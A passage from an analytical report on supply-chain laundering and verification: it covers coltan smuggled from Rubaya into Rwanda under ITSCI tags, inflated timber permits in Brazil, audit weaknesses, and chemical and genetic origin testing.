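The range comes almost entirely from the sawmill yield. Old stock or records that nobody entered could also explain some of the gap, but they are a poor explanation for the port region around Belém, which grows no ipê and still accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the unexplained volume. The weak control in Belém was the credit system, which did not link one transaction with the next, so a trader could sell more timber than it had bought.

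Franca and colleagues found that only about 19 percent of the ipê sold as legal had none of these warning signs. The signs indicate risk, so the other 81 percent was not necessarily stolen.

### Numbered tags on bags of ore

The tin industry's trade association set up the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative, or ITSCI, in 2009, and the tantalum industry's body joined later. The scheme traces bags of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore in central Africa. A government agent working for the scheme seals each bag and attaches a uniquely numbered tag. In the Congo, the ore qualifies only if it comes from a mine that the government has validated as free of armed groups and child labour. In Rwanda, where armed groups are not known to control mines, the main worry is ore smuggled in from the Congo.

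ITSCI deliberately limits the supply of tags. It says agents receive them every two weeks, in numbers that depend on how much each mine could plausibly produce. The scheme also logs suspicious events as "incidents", grades them by seriousness, warns its members and can suspend them. Members include smelters, traders and exporters, and levies on tagged exports pay for most of the scheme.

A mineral tag, like a timber permit in Peru, turns an estimate of production into permission to move that amount. If the estimate for a mine is too high, or if agents tag ore from somewhere else, the tag is still genuine and its number is still in the database. ITSCI says it supports companies' own due diligence and does not certify minerals, but many buyers treat the tag as proof.

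### Rubaya

The hills around Rubaya, in Congo's North Kivu province, supply about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. Armed groups raided the mines repeatedly during 2023, and ITSCI stopped tagging there that December. M23, the rebel group that Rwanda supports, took the main roads around Rubaya late that year and held the mines by April 2024.

The coltan then went to Rwanda. Global Witness (2026) reports in *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* that UN experts estimated that more than 120 tonnes a month crossed the border between May and October 2024, and called it the largest contamination of the region's mineral supply chains in a decade. At that rate, a year's smuggling would exceed the 1,046 tonnes that Rwanda reported exporting in 2021. The UN experts estimated that M23 earned $800,000 a month from taxing the coltan. A trader told Global Witness that he paid M23 $4 a kilo and the Rwandan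 government another $3, and had to show M23's receipt at roadblocks and at the border.

Before M23 captured the border city of Goma in January 2025, smugglers took coltan into Rwanda across quiet stretches of the border. Afterwards much of it crossed at Goma in view of Rwandan officials, and Global Witness observed some of the officials recording it. Traders usually took it to the capital, Kigali, where exporters often mixed it with Rwandan ore.

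Four traders who sold Rubaya coltan to ITSCI members said it received ITSCI tags. One described an exporter's staff coming to tag coltan from the Rubaya area, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". In at least two cases the buyers attached the tags themselves, although that is the job of Rwanda's mining agency. The link between the tag and the mine failed because an agent, or a buyer with a supply of tags, could attach them hundreds of kilometres from the mine without seeing what had been dug there.

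Rwanda's export figures fit this account, with one complication:

| Year | Coltan exports that Rwanda reported, in tonnes |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,046 |
| 2022 | 1,305 |
| 2023 | 2,070 |
| 2024 | 2,384 |
| 2025 | 2,743 |

Rwanda's exports grew more than 2.5 times in four years, but the biggest jump came in 2023, before M23 held the mines, so the seizure of the mines cannot by itself explain the boom. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already heavy by then, which is plausible because there were raids that year and the UN had reported ore going from Rubaya to Rwanda. ITSCI attributes part of the growth to investment in Rwandan mining.

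Seven companies handled almost 85 percent of Rwanda's coltan exports from January 2023 to September 2025. After a year-long investigation in which it interviewed more than 70 people, Global Witness concluded that at least five of them had bought coltan from Rubaya: African Panther Resources, Boss Mining Solution, Kanzamin, Philbert Trading Minerals and Sunrise Metal Company.

The evidence against the five is uneven. Five traders said they had sold Rubaya coltan to African Panther. Four said they had sold it to Kanzamin, three of them referring to the period of M23's occupation, and an employee confirmed it. Two smugglers identified Philbert as a buyer. The evidence against Boss Mining Solution comes from one trader and a separate report by the UN experts. The case against Sunrise rests mostly on its offer to buy from a researcher posing as a trader from Rubaya and to help the researcher across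 the border. The offer suggests that Sunrise was willing to buy, and perhaps had some experience of doing so, but it doesn't show that a purchase took place. Elsewhere in the report, Global Witness says only that it suspects Sunrise. None of the five replied to Global Witness's request for comment, though African Panther had earlier denied buying conflict coltan.

### The reply, and how far to trust a smuggler

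In a June 2026 response, ITSCI said that Global Witness had identified no specific shipment linked to conflict financing, relied heavily on old allegations, and judged whole companies by association. It denied that Rwandan agents could get unlimited tags. It also said it had suspended four of the named exporters in 2025 or 2026, along with a fifth that the report did not name, and had opened high-level incidents against three more. In 2025 it recorded 184 incidents about implausible volumes or misused tags, 44 of them in the most serious class.

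The objection about shipments is partly fair. People who admit to smuggling may exaggerate, repeat what colleagues told them, or name a rival's customer, and Global Witness does not identify them, so nobody else can question them. Even an honest smuggler usually knows who bought his bags but not where the buyer sent them. But once an exporter has mixed the ore, no witness could connect Rubaya to a particular container, so requiring proof of each shipment means requiring evidence that laundering destroys.

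In 2024 ITSCI tags covered about 2,350 of the 2,384 tonnes of coltan that Rwanda reported exporting, so practically any Rubaya coltan in the official exports carried ITSCI tags. Some Rubaya coltan may have left the country unrecorded, since other countries reported importing over 2,900 tonnes from Rwanda, roughly 520 more than it declared. But at 120 tonnes a month, at least 720 tonnes of Rubaya coltan arrived in Rwanda between May and October. Even if all 520 unrecorded tonnes came from Rubaya, the other 200 or so must have been exported with ITSCI tags, moved on through another country such as Uganda, or kept in warehouses through the end of the year.

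This calculation depends on the UN's estimate, which ITSCI doubts, pointing out that its tagged exports rose by only about 300 tonnes in 2024. Import statistics also contain errors, and a cargo that leaves in December may be counted in the next year's imports. It is reasonable to infer that much of the coltan was exported under ITSCI tags, but the tonnage is uncertain.

Other evidence is weaker. One laboratory sample that Global Witness saw had a tantalum grade of over 41 percent, much higher than is typical of Rwandan coltan, but the laboratory declined to comment. The Luxembourg-based trader Traxys, which bought most of African Panther's coltan until March 2025, says that the minerals it received differed from Congolese ones and came from identified Rwandan mines. A chemical test can match ore to a deposit, but Rwanda has refused to apply it.

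Suspension was easy to get around. African Panther lost its ITSCI membership in March 2025 and got it back three months later. Sunrise stopped exporting after its suspension that April. At the same time, Better Off Equipment & Solutions, which had the same address in its corporate documents, began exporting to three of Sunrise's former customers. Neither company replied to Global Witness.

Exporters could also change schemes. Better Mining, a rival system run by the consultancy SLR, took on Philbert in November 2025, the same month ITSCI suspended the exporter. Better Mining had been working with another exporter, Space Mining, since March, and ITSCI suspended that company in October. Traders told Global Witness that both companies had bought Rubaya coltan while working with Better Mining. Better Mining denies tagging any conflict coltan. It says it controls how tags are issued, monitors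 sites and has outside auditors, and that Global Witness has shown no evidence that such material entered its system. Better Mining does not publish a list of its members or the risks it finds, so its denial is harder for outsiders to check than ITSCI's.

By 2025 a substantial part of Rwanda's coltan trade ran outside ITSCI. ITSCI traced 2,038 tonnes that year, while Rwanda's export figures show 2,743 tonnes and other countries' import figures show 3,264. If the three totals are comparable, some 700 tonnes left under other tracing systems and about 520 more are missing from Rwanda's export figures. ITSCI cites the gap to argue that it is no longer the dominant scheme. The gap also suggests that a suspended exporter can find another route to market.

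The dispute over the remedy repeats the argument over the 2010 embargo. Global Witness wants companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves Rubaya, unless they have checked the ore's origin and grade themselves before export. ITSCI replies that Rwanda has real coltan mines and that a general boycott would hurt the people who work in them. Both are probably right. A buyer who relies only on the tag cannot tell ore mined in Rwanda from ore that M23 controls.

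### A new country of origin

Goods can also be given a false origin in a country that did not produce them. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned Russian wood, including the birch plywood that furniture makers and builders had bought in large quantities. Earthsight, a British campaign group, reported in 2025 that Russian birch plywood was still reaching the EU labelled as the product of other countries.

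A dealer can commit fraud by unpacking Russian plywood in, say, Turkey or Kazakhstan and shipping it on with new papers. A factory can also buy Russian logs or veneer (thin sheets of wood) and make the plywood itself. Its invoice is then accurate about where the board was made, and customs may accept that country as the origin. But the wood is still Russian, and the EU importer has to take the factory's word for where the tree grew.

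Customs figures are the natural way to spot this trade, for example when a country with little birch forest suddenly starts supplying birch plywood just as Russia's direct sales stop. In 2024 the EU extended its anti-dumping duty on Russian birch plywood, an extra charge on goods sold at unfairly low prices, to boards shipped from Turkey and Kazakhstan. The duty applies to whole countries, so an honest mill has to apply for an exemption.

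Importers' due diligence failed here, because many evidently accepted the country of harvest from suppliers that had good reason to misstate it. The Florida couple who had Chinese plywood repacked in Malaysia exploited a similar weakness in American duties. They were caught partly because containers can be traced from port to port. Veneer is harder to trace once a real factory has turned it into a different product with a different tariff code.

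Traders can obscure where goods came from without handling them. Several Rwandan coltan exporters sold to trading companies in the United Arab Emirates or Hong Kong that shared owners or directors with them. The ore went by sea from Tanzania or Kenya, mostly to smelters in China. Global Witness saw little that these intermediaries added and thought their purpose was probably to obscure the supply chain. Its industry sources agreed. A smelter that buys through a Dubai trader has to request records from one more company to trace the ore to the mine.

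### Officials who hand out the papers

In the cases so far, officials may have been deceived, but sometimes they take part in the scheme. According to Global Witness's *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022), agents tagged nearly 83 tonnes of ore around Nzibira, a trading centre in the Congolese province of South Kivu, in the first quarter of 2021, though the validated mines nearby had produced less than a fifth of that. At Lubuhu, agents tagged about 15 times as much tin ore as the two local validated mines had produced. Officials, traders and miners said most of Nzibira's tagged ore came from unvalidated mines, some of them controlled by militias.

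These frauds were crude. One trader had declared ore from a mine everybody knew had been idle for a year. At another site, an official told Global Witness that he could tag ore without knowing its source. A consultant for Pact, the American organisation that ran ITSCI's fieldwork, had concluded years earlier that government officials and local ITSCI agents knew what was happening at Nzibira and were covering it up. ITSCI and Pact disputed the estimates for Nzibira and Lubuhu and denied that the supply chains there were contaminated.

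The same thing seems to have happened on the Rwandan side. A smuggler told Global Witness in the later investigation that he could phone the mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. Another trader collected his tags at Kibumba, a town on the Congolese side of the border. ITSCI says that its own tags are not available this way but that other schemes' tags may be. It is unclear from the smuggler's account which tags he meant.

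A small group of the people in charge of Brazilian logging permits accounted for the worst exaggeration, at rates that suggested corruption, according to Oregon State University, whose researcher Mark Schulze worked on the study by Brancalion and colleagues. If loggers everywhere were fooling honest officials, the exaggeration would probably be spread more evenly. But these few officials may only have been careless, or may have worked in the districts with the most ambitious fraudsters.

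In such cases the supervision of the issuer fails, and for ordinary reasons. The Congolese agents are poorly paid, and some ITSCI field staff allegedly took a cut. Officials also saw each tagged bag as one kept from Rwanda, so tagging everything seemed patriotic. ITSCI depends on levies from exporters of tagged minerals, so strictness costs it money, although it denies any conflict of interest. A separate non-profit has run it since May 2026. The Cameroonian officials who certified Central African diamonds were in a similar position, since Cameroon would have earned nothing from the stones they rejected.

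### What each route costs, and what gave it away

Few sources give prices, but the cases differ clearly in what a launderer has to spend and in what betrayed him.

| Point of entry | What the launderer pays for | Scale in the documented case | Data that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated source | A false entry in an inventory | 36 percent of Pará's ipê came in on valid permits with implausible yields | Yields per hectare, missing stumps |
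| Genuine labels on smuggled goods | Transport and taxes of about $7 a kilo | Over 120 tonnes of coltan a month | Export growth, mismatched trade figures, ore grade, smugglers' accounts |
| A third country | Extra freight, repacking or a factory | Hundreds of shipments in the Florida plywood case | Shipping routes, sudden exports from unlikely countries |
| Complicit issuer | A bribe or a share of the proceeds | Over 80 percent of the ore tagged around Nzibira in one quarter | Tagged weight against mine output |

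Inventing trees is the cheapest method because the false entry can be made before anyone has moved a log. Geography limits it, since an inflated permit in Pará is most useful to someone who can steal trees nearby or find a sawmill willing to take credits and timber from different places. Transshipment costs more per tonne, which is one reason it suits goods that face a high duty or a ban. Avoiding the American duties on Chinese plywood saved enough to pay for a detour through Malaysia.

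Smuggled coltan can still find buyers after taxes of $7 a kilo, but smugglers need a neighbouring country whose own mines are large enough to hide it. Rwanda's development board has claimed an annual output of 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of tin, tantalum and tungsten ores, which would make the country's exports look plausible. The UN experts found that this figure contradicts Rwanda's own statistics office, independent geological studies and ITSCI's records. Overstated mine output gives smuggled ore an apparently legal origin, as invented trees do for illegal timber at Brazilian sawmills.

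Impossible quantities can show that somebody cheated, but not who. Smugglers name people, but their accounts are hard to confirm. The two kinds of evidence agree for Rubaya, so the general finding is much stronger than the case against any one exporter.

### Would more paperwork have stopped any of this?

In most of these cases the launderers had complete files. The Peruvian loggers submitted the species, volume and GPS position of every tree, and ipê from Pará had more than 300,000 transport records. If either system had required another signature, the fraudsters would have supplied that too. An extra form would do even less against a corrupt official, who would fill it in for them.

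Requiring more documents can also make things worse for honest firms. *Illegal logging as a disincentive*, a study that simulated thirty years of logging in the Brazilian Amazon, estimated net profits of $45.1 billion (about $36 per cubic metre) if everyone obeyed the law and $53.6 billion (about $41 per cubic metre) with illegal logging. A company that pays for a real inventory competes with one that makes its inventory up. A rule that raises the cost of real inventories without making it more likely that anyone will check the fake ones increases the honest company's disadvantage.

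Yet the records did expose the fraud. OSINFOR's inspectors could look for a stump only because the company had to state where the tree stood. Brancalion and Franca needed the volumes and areas on the permits, and Global Witness made heavy use of ITSCI's published incidents. A document is therefore useful if it contains a claim that someone can test, and if someone will test it before the goods have gone. Mongabay's *Legal logging concessions drive illegal logging in Peru* (2014) quotes the researchers' view that illegal logging will probably persist until the law focuses on verifying extraction at the source instead of on transit documents. Kugler reports that local authorities in Brazil often cannot verify extraction because they lack the staff and the means to identify tree species.

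Linking existing records would cost less than sending inspectors to every parcel. If cancelling a permit in Pará had automatically cancelled its credits, 16 percent of the ipê would have lost the paperwork that made it appear legal. Flows from invalid permits shrank to almost nothing in 2018 and 2019, after Brazil had worked on connecting the two systems. Franca and colleagues think this probably helped, but they cannot rule out that flows fell because officials had stopped cancelling permits, at a time when enforcement in the Amazon was declining.

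No record totals each coltan mine's output across all the schemes that tag its ore. Suppose a Rwandan mine can produce 10 tonnes a month. It could register 10 tonnes under ITSCI and perhaps another 10 under a second scheme without access to ITSCI's records. Global Witness wants Rwanda, ITSCI and Better Mining to publish production figures for each mine. ITSCI says that this goes beyond the OECD's guidance, which protects commercial confidentiality, and that its own checks of individual mines and transactions are more informative than national totals. It declined to share the data behind those checks.

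## What audits can and cannot see

A company that doubts its suppliers' papers can ask an outside auditor to check them. Most of the schemes described so far depend on outside audits at some point. The EU makes most importers of conflict minerals hire an auditor, Indonesia's timber licences depend on audits, and Better Mining cites its outside auditors when it denies tagging Rubaya coltan. How much an audit proves depends on what the auditor examines and who chooses and pays them.

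### The parts of an audit

An audit starts with a scope, which sets the standard to apply, the sites to visit and the period to cover. LBMA's *Third Party Audit Guidance* (2018), written for auditors of gold refiners, defines the work as using "suitable criteria" to evaluate something that another party is responsible for. The auditor's conclusion covers only those criteria.

The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body with more than 500 member companies, runs the main audit programme for smelters. Gabos (2026) describes how it works in *The Responsible Minerals Initiative*. The basic audit covers risks such as payments to armed groups, forced labour and bribery, while a separate, wider audit covers deforestation. The auditors walk through the plant, read documents, interview managers and examine a sample of transactions in detail. Reviewers then check the report. If the smelter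 meets the standard, RMI adds it to a public list of "conformant" smelters. If not, it gets a plan for correcting the problems and free technical help.

Some auditors never visit the site. The London Metal Exchange's *Guidance Note for Track B audits* tells auditors of metal producers that the exchange does not expect in-person visits. The producer can supply records, photos and live video instead.

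### Checking procedures and checking goods

An auditor can examine a firm's procedures or its goods. RMI's audits mainly examine procedures, or in Gabos's words, whether a smelter's "management systems" meet the standard. Auditors check, for example, whether the smelter records the mine behind each purchase and follows up warning signs. An audit of the goods would check whether a particular drum of ore came from the mine on its label. Even excellent procedures can miss smuggled ore if the supplier lies convincingly, and a careless smelter may happen to buy only clean ore.

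The two overlap, because RMI's auditors also verify the country of origin and check individual transactions. But they do this largely from documents, so a bigger sample is not much help if the documents are false. Suppose that 5 percent of a smelter's purchases are smuggled and the auditor picks 25 purchases at random. If the auditor recognises every smuggled lot, the chance of finding at least one is

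1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72 percent.

If the smuggled lots have convincing papers and the auditor recognises only one in ten, the chance falls to

1 − 0.995²⁵ ≈ 12 percent.

Checking 100 purchases instead of 25 would raise that to only 39 percent.

### Eight smelters that passed

Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of the coltan Rwanda exported between 2023 and September 2025. Six are in China, one is in Kazakhstan and one is in Thailand. All eight passed audits under RMI's programme in 2024 and 2025. All but one of the audits covered at least part of the period when M23 held the Rubaya mines.

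This does not mean that the auditors missed something at every smelter. The Thai one, Taniobis, says it stopped buying from Rwanda and the Congo at the end of 2023, before M23 took the mines. Global Witness claims that at least four of the eight probably processed conflict coltan, and the evidence against them is uneven:

- Jiujiang Tanbre received coltan from African Panther through Traxys. This is the strongest case against a Chinese smelter, because five traders said they had sold Rubaya coltan to African Panther.
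- Ningxia Orient bought from Sunrise, but it is not certain that Sunrise bought Rubaya coltan.
- Jiujiang Jinxin bought from Sunrise too, and may have received coltan from Boss Mining Solution.
- Ulba, in Kazakhstan, confirmed buying from East Rise, a Hong Kong trader that the United States sanctioned in August 2025 for trading conflict minerals. Ulba denies that its coltan was linked to the conflict and says it stopped buying from the region in May 2024.

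The three Chinese smelters also deny the claims and say that their due diligence follows the OECD's guidance.

Even a diligent auditor would have struggled to catch smuggled ore. A smelter that buys from a high-risk source must judge whether the mine could have produced the amount it bought, and the auditor reviews that judgement. But Rwandan mining companies often have many customers, and neither the smelter nor the auditor usually knows how much the other customers bought. A mine could therefore sell more than it produces without any single purchase looking implausible.

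RMI said the claim that its audits cannot ensure that smelters are conflict-free was unfounded. It said many of Global Witness's data points predated the escalation of the war, and that ore can take a long time to reach a smelter. At least one shipment had spent more than 12 months in a warehouse, so auditors might not review some shipments from 2024 and 2025 until 2026. RMI declined to identify that shipment, citing confidentiality.

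Such delays could explain why an audit missed particular shipments, but not how an auditor could detect a mine that sells more than it produces. They also make the list of approved smelters a less reliable guide for buyers, because a smelter's latest audit may not cover the ore it is melting now.

The list nevertheless gained legal weight in 2025, when the EU recognised RMI's programme under its conflict minerals regulation. Importers can now rely on the programme to show that they meet their due diligence duties. RMI plans to formally revise the smelter standard in 2027. Global Witness wants the new audits to include chemical tests and enough data to check each mine's output.

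Some customers still accept a passed audit as sufficient assurance. Samsung told Global Witness that it had reviewed its dealings with Ningxia Orient and had no concerns, citing the smelter's RMI audit. Ericsson also noted that the smelters had passed, but said it would review the specific cases. Apple had already told its suppliers that their smelters must suspend purchases of the four metals from the Congo and Rwanda, out of concern that the industry's certification schemes could no longer do the required due diligence. Amazon (2026) said in July that it was requesting additional due diligence from suppliers linked to the smelters in the report.

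### The audits that the Commerce Department did not check

Section 1502 required the US Commerce Department to assess the accuracy of the independent audits that companies filed with their conflict minerals reports, with a first report due in January 2013. GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) reports that the department had still not submitted one by July 2016 and had assessed none of the ten audits companies filed in 2014 and 2015. The department had set up a team that March, but officials said they lacked the expertise to review audits. GAO recommended that the department send Congress a plan with deadlines, and the department agreed.

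By January 2018 the department had reviewed the 19 audits filed in 2016 and planned to review the 16 from 2017, but it refused to recommend better auditing practices while the SEC was reconsidering its rule. In 2019 it said it would do no more until the SEC had decided how to respond to the court ruling on the "conflict free" labels. The SEC did not revise the rule, and in 2021 the department reported that it had not assessed any audits from 2018 to 2020 and could not confirm how many there were. GAO's recommendation, by then almost ten years old, was still open in February 2026.

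### Wood pellets from trees that nobody cut

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) runs one of the best-known labels for responsibly produced wood. Private certifiers audit each firm in the chain, from the forest to the final seller, and Assurance Services International (ASI) works with FSC to check the system. *FSC Transaction Verification*, published by the certifier Preferred by Nature, reports that under the original design nobody systematically compared the amount a firm said it had bought with the amount its supplier said it had sold. A trader could therefore record uncertified wood as a certified purchase, and the supplier's auditor would have no reason to notice.

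FSC addresses this by collecting both buyers' and sellers' records for a chosen product and period. Firms submit the volumes they bought and sold, with identifiers such as invoice numbers, according to FSC's *Supply Chain Integrity*. If a pellet maker records buying 400 tonnes of certified wood from a supplier whose books show a sale of 100 tonnes, investigators can see which transaction to examine.

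In March 2021 FSC and ASI began checking the wood pellet supply chain in Asia, using the 2020 transactions of 139 certified firms. FSC's *Preliminary Results of Transaction Verification in Asia Wood Pellets Supply Chain* (2021) reported mismatched volumes and possible false claims. One of the firms, the pellet maker An Viet Phat Energy, had documents showing purchases of certified wood. ASI then had some of the company's suppliers assessed and found that nobody had harvested the certified forests and that the suppliers had sold the company no certified wood, according to Brand Spur's *FSC Blocks An Viet Phat Energy for Making False Claims* (2022). FSC barred the company for three and a half years.

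Argus Media reported that the company blamed a mix-up between raw materials for pellets sold to South Korea and to Japan, which have different sustainability rules. A mix-up could explain why the wrong wood went into a batch of pellets, but it does not easily explain papers recording purchases that the suppliers never made.

Comparing a buyer's records with its supplier's exposes fraud only if the records disagree. A colluding supplier can report the same false sale as the buyer, and investigators then have to compare the sale with the forest's harvest. FSC also checks only selected products, so fraud can continue elsewhere or resume later. Preferred by Nature reports that a 2017 check on charcoal in Europe found firms knowingly selling uncertified goods as certified. A later charcoal check, begun in 2020, still found an "unacceptably high" number of potential false claims and several frauds,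 according to FSC's *Integrity risks found in charcoal supply chains* (2022).

FSC denies that false claims are widespread and calls the evidence outdated and unverified. Lesprom's *FSC defends integrity amid criticism* reports that FSC pointed to its checks on birch plywood, which led it to bar four firms, and said its members would vote on a motion to introduce volume tracking.

### When the audited firm pays

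An auditor who could detect fraud may have a financial reason not to report it. In the London Metal Exchange's scheme, the producer and the auditor agree on the price, and producers may ask several approved auditors for quotes. A producer can therefore look for a lenient auditor as well as a low price, so a strict auditor risks losing clients.

Reputation, however, discourages leniency, because attentive buyers put less value on a pass from an auditor known to be lenient. RMI also approves audit firms, reviews their performance and runs a programme to monitor auditors' work. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether such safeguards are enough, because that requires an independent measurement of what the auditor was supposed to report.

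### The experiment in Gujarat

Economists obtained such measurements for factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit that they commission and pay for themselves. As safeguards, the regulator already recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

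In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the required measurements.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a new system for 2009 and 2010, which made four changes:

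- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

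Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories that had stayed in the old system, without warning their auditors. This showed how far reports differed from independent measurements under each system:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of smoke particles that fell just below the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of smoke particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
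| How much more often auditors reported any pollutant as within the limit than the repeat readings did | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7 percent of factories as over the limit for smoke particles, while repeat readings showed that 59 percent were over it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from the new incentives and not just from better auditors joining the scheme.

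The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. At factories whose water got no further treatment, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre for one common measure of organic waste, for which the legal limit is 30. Part of the difference comes from several extremely dirty factories in the old system. The researchers think the highest readings were genuine, but capping them reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

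Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear even if its auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close a factory or ordered its power cut off more than 70 percent of the time when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when a reading was no more than 1.5 times the limit.

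The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay mattered, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time.

### Would the same reforms work for supply chains?

The conflict of interest carries over. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hired its own auditor. An industry scheme could easily copy the payment and assignment rules by collecting a levy from every smelter and choosing the auditors itself.

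The repeat checks are harder to copy for minerals. An engineer can measure a factory's smoke again ten days later, but once a smelter has melted the ore, a second auditor can only reread the same papers. If the papers are convincing forgeries, two honest auditors will reach the same wrong conclusion, and paying for accuracy would reward them for it. The reforms help when an auditor has a reason to hide a truth they know or could easily discover, but they help much less when the auditor cannot discover it.

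A supply chain also lacks a regulator like Gujarat's, which could close any factory in the state. Most of the smelters that process Rwandan coltan are in China, outside the reach of American and European regulators. Firms may also be able to switch schemes. Better Mining works with at least two Rwandan exporters that ITSCI has suspended, and a smelter that disliked its assigned auditor might likewise look for another programme. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and that auditors and re-checkers might start to collude over a period longer than two years.

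The pellet case suggests how to do a useful repeat check. Investigators compared An Viet Phat's papers with its suppliers' records, and assessors checked whether anyone had harvested the forests. For coltan, the equivalent would be to visit a random sample of the mines named in smelters' records and compare each mine's output with its sales to every buyer. That would require the smelters and tracing schemes to share purchase data they now keep confidential.

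## Testing the goods instead of the papers

When documents may be forged, a laboratory can sometimes test the wood or ore itself. It looks for an *origin fingerprint*, a chemical, isotopic, genetic or anatomical property that indicates where a material came from or what it is. Dietrich and Melcher, in *Mineral Raw Material Supply Chain Transparency and Traceability*, call such analysis the "least corruptible" way to establish a mineral's origin, because people can get around documents and barcodes.

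A laboratory has to compare its sample with reference samples collected at known places. To check a claim that timber grew in Latvia, it mainly needs reference samples from Latvia, but to find out where unlabelled timber grew, it needs samples from everywhere the tree could have grown.

### What wood can reveal

In wood anatomy, an expert cuts a clean surface, examines the cell pattern with a hand lens or microscope, and compares it with identified specimens in a collection. This usually gives the genus but not the species, because botanists separate species mainly by flowers, fruit and leaves, which a plank doesn't have. The method rarely narrows the origin beyond a continent or broad region. An anatomist could have shown that Lumber Liquidators' "mahogany" was merpauh, but not that its "Welsh" oak was Mongolian, since both belong to the oak genus.

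DNA can identify the species of a piece of timber and sometimes the region it came from. Trees breed mostly with nearby trees, so some gene variants are more common in one region than another. The differences are usually small, so a laboratory has to combine many of them. Suppose 60 percent of northern trees and 40 percent of southern trees carry each of 20 independent variants. A typical northern tree carries 12 of them and lacks 8, a result that is 1.5^(12−8), or about 5, times as likely for a northern tree as for a southern one. With 200 such variants the ratio is 1.5^40, or about 11 million. *Harnessing Genomic Information for Identifying the Geographic Origin* applies the approach to five North American species. The method needs reference samples from across each species' range, and it can mislead if a plantation grew from imported seed, because DNA reflects where the tree's ancestors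 lived.

Stable isotopes reflect where the tree itself grew. Isotopes are atoms of one element with different masses. Trees take hydrogen and oxygen from rainwater, and the proportion of heavier atoms in rain changes with latitude and distance from the sea. Trace elements such as strontium and zinc come from the soil, which can change over shorter distances. Earlier researchers used them to distinguish logging concessions 50 kilometres apart.

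### Seventy-three products from American shops

Wiedenhoeft, Simeone and colleagues (2019), in *Fraud and misrepresentation in retail forest products*, used wood anatomy to check retailers' product descriptions. They bought 73 products from 29 large American retailers, including furniture, kitchen tools, sports equipment and musical instruments, and chose ones whose descriptions named a wood with a high risk of illegal logging. Anatomists examined 183 pieces of wood from these products without seeing the descriptions.

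Of the 73 products, 45 (62 percent) had at least one false description. Forty contained the wrong wood, and fifteen had the wrong construction, such as veneer over cheaper board sold as solid wood. Ten had both faults.

The researchers warn against applying the 62 percent to all American shops, because they deliberately picked risky products. They think about a fifth of the wrong-wood cases could be honest mistakes. A false name does not prove illegal logging, since a seller may be passing off a cheap wood as an expensive one. The study could not test where the trees grew, because a wood's anatomy seldom shows its origin and the shops rarely said where it came from.

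### Birch from Russia and its neighbours

Sanctions on Russian wood made it more urgent to establish where timber comes from. Mortier, Truszkowski and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for tracing timber following the Ukraine invasion*, assembled 929 reference samples of birch, beech, pine and oak from eastern Europe and measured their isotopes and trace elements. Since nobody can sample every forest, they used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that estimates the value at each point on a map from the samples around it, and how uncertain that estimate is.

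To check a claim, they calculate how badly the wood fits each point *x* in the country named:

S(x) = Σ (yⱼ − μⱼ(x))² / σⱼ(x)²

Here yⱼ is the wood's measured value for one isotope or element, μⱼ(x) is the value expected at that point, and σⱼ(x) is the uncertainty. The sum runs over all the isotopes and elements. Testers reject the claimed origin only if S(x) is implausibly high at every point in the country. A large country is therefore harder to rule out than a small one. A poorly sampled country is also harder to rule out, because high uncertainty makes S(x) smaller.

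The researchers held back some of their samples and tested each against true and false claims. For birch, the method rejected 40 percent of false country claims and accepted about 95 percent of true ones. When the claim named a block of forest a quarter of a degree on each side (about 28 kilometres from north to south), it rejected 60 percent of false claims but accepted only 90 percent of true ones. For Russian birch with a false claimed origin, the more precise claims raised the share rejected from 59 to 82 percent. The EU Deforestation Regulation requires plot locations, which should make these tests more useful.

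The method distinguishes distant countries much better than neighbouring ones. It usually rejected Russian birch declared as Slovak, but often accepted Ukrainian birch declared as Romanian. When the researchers used it to estimate where birch came from without a declared origin, its estimates were off by 229 kilometres on average. The area it gave as 95 percent likely to contain the true origin covered about 333,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Finland.

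### Grains of ore

Germany's geological survey, the BGR, has been developing an "analytical fingerprint" for tin, tantalum and tungsten ores since 2006. BGR's *AFP Method* describes the steps. A sampler takes 50 to 200 grams of ore, and a laboratory sets some of it in resin and polishes the surface. Technicians use an electron microscope to pick out about 50 grains of the ore mineral. They vaporise a little of each grain with a laser to measure its chemical elements and the uranium and lead isotopes that indicate its age. They compare the results with reference samples from the mine named in the papers.

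Ore varies from grain to grain even within one mine, so the laboratory compares whole distributions. For each element, let F(c) be the share of grains in the shipment with a concentration of at most *c*, and G(c) the same share in the reference sample. The difference between them is

D = max |F(c) − G(c)|.

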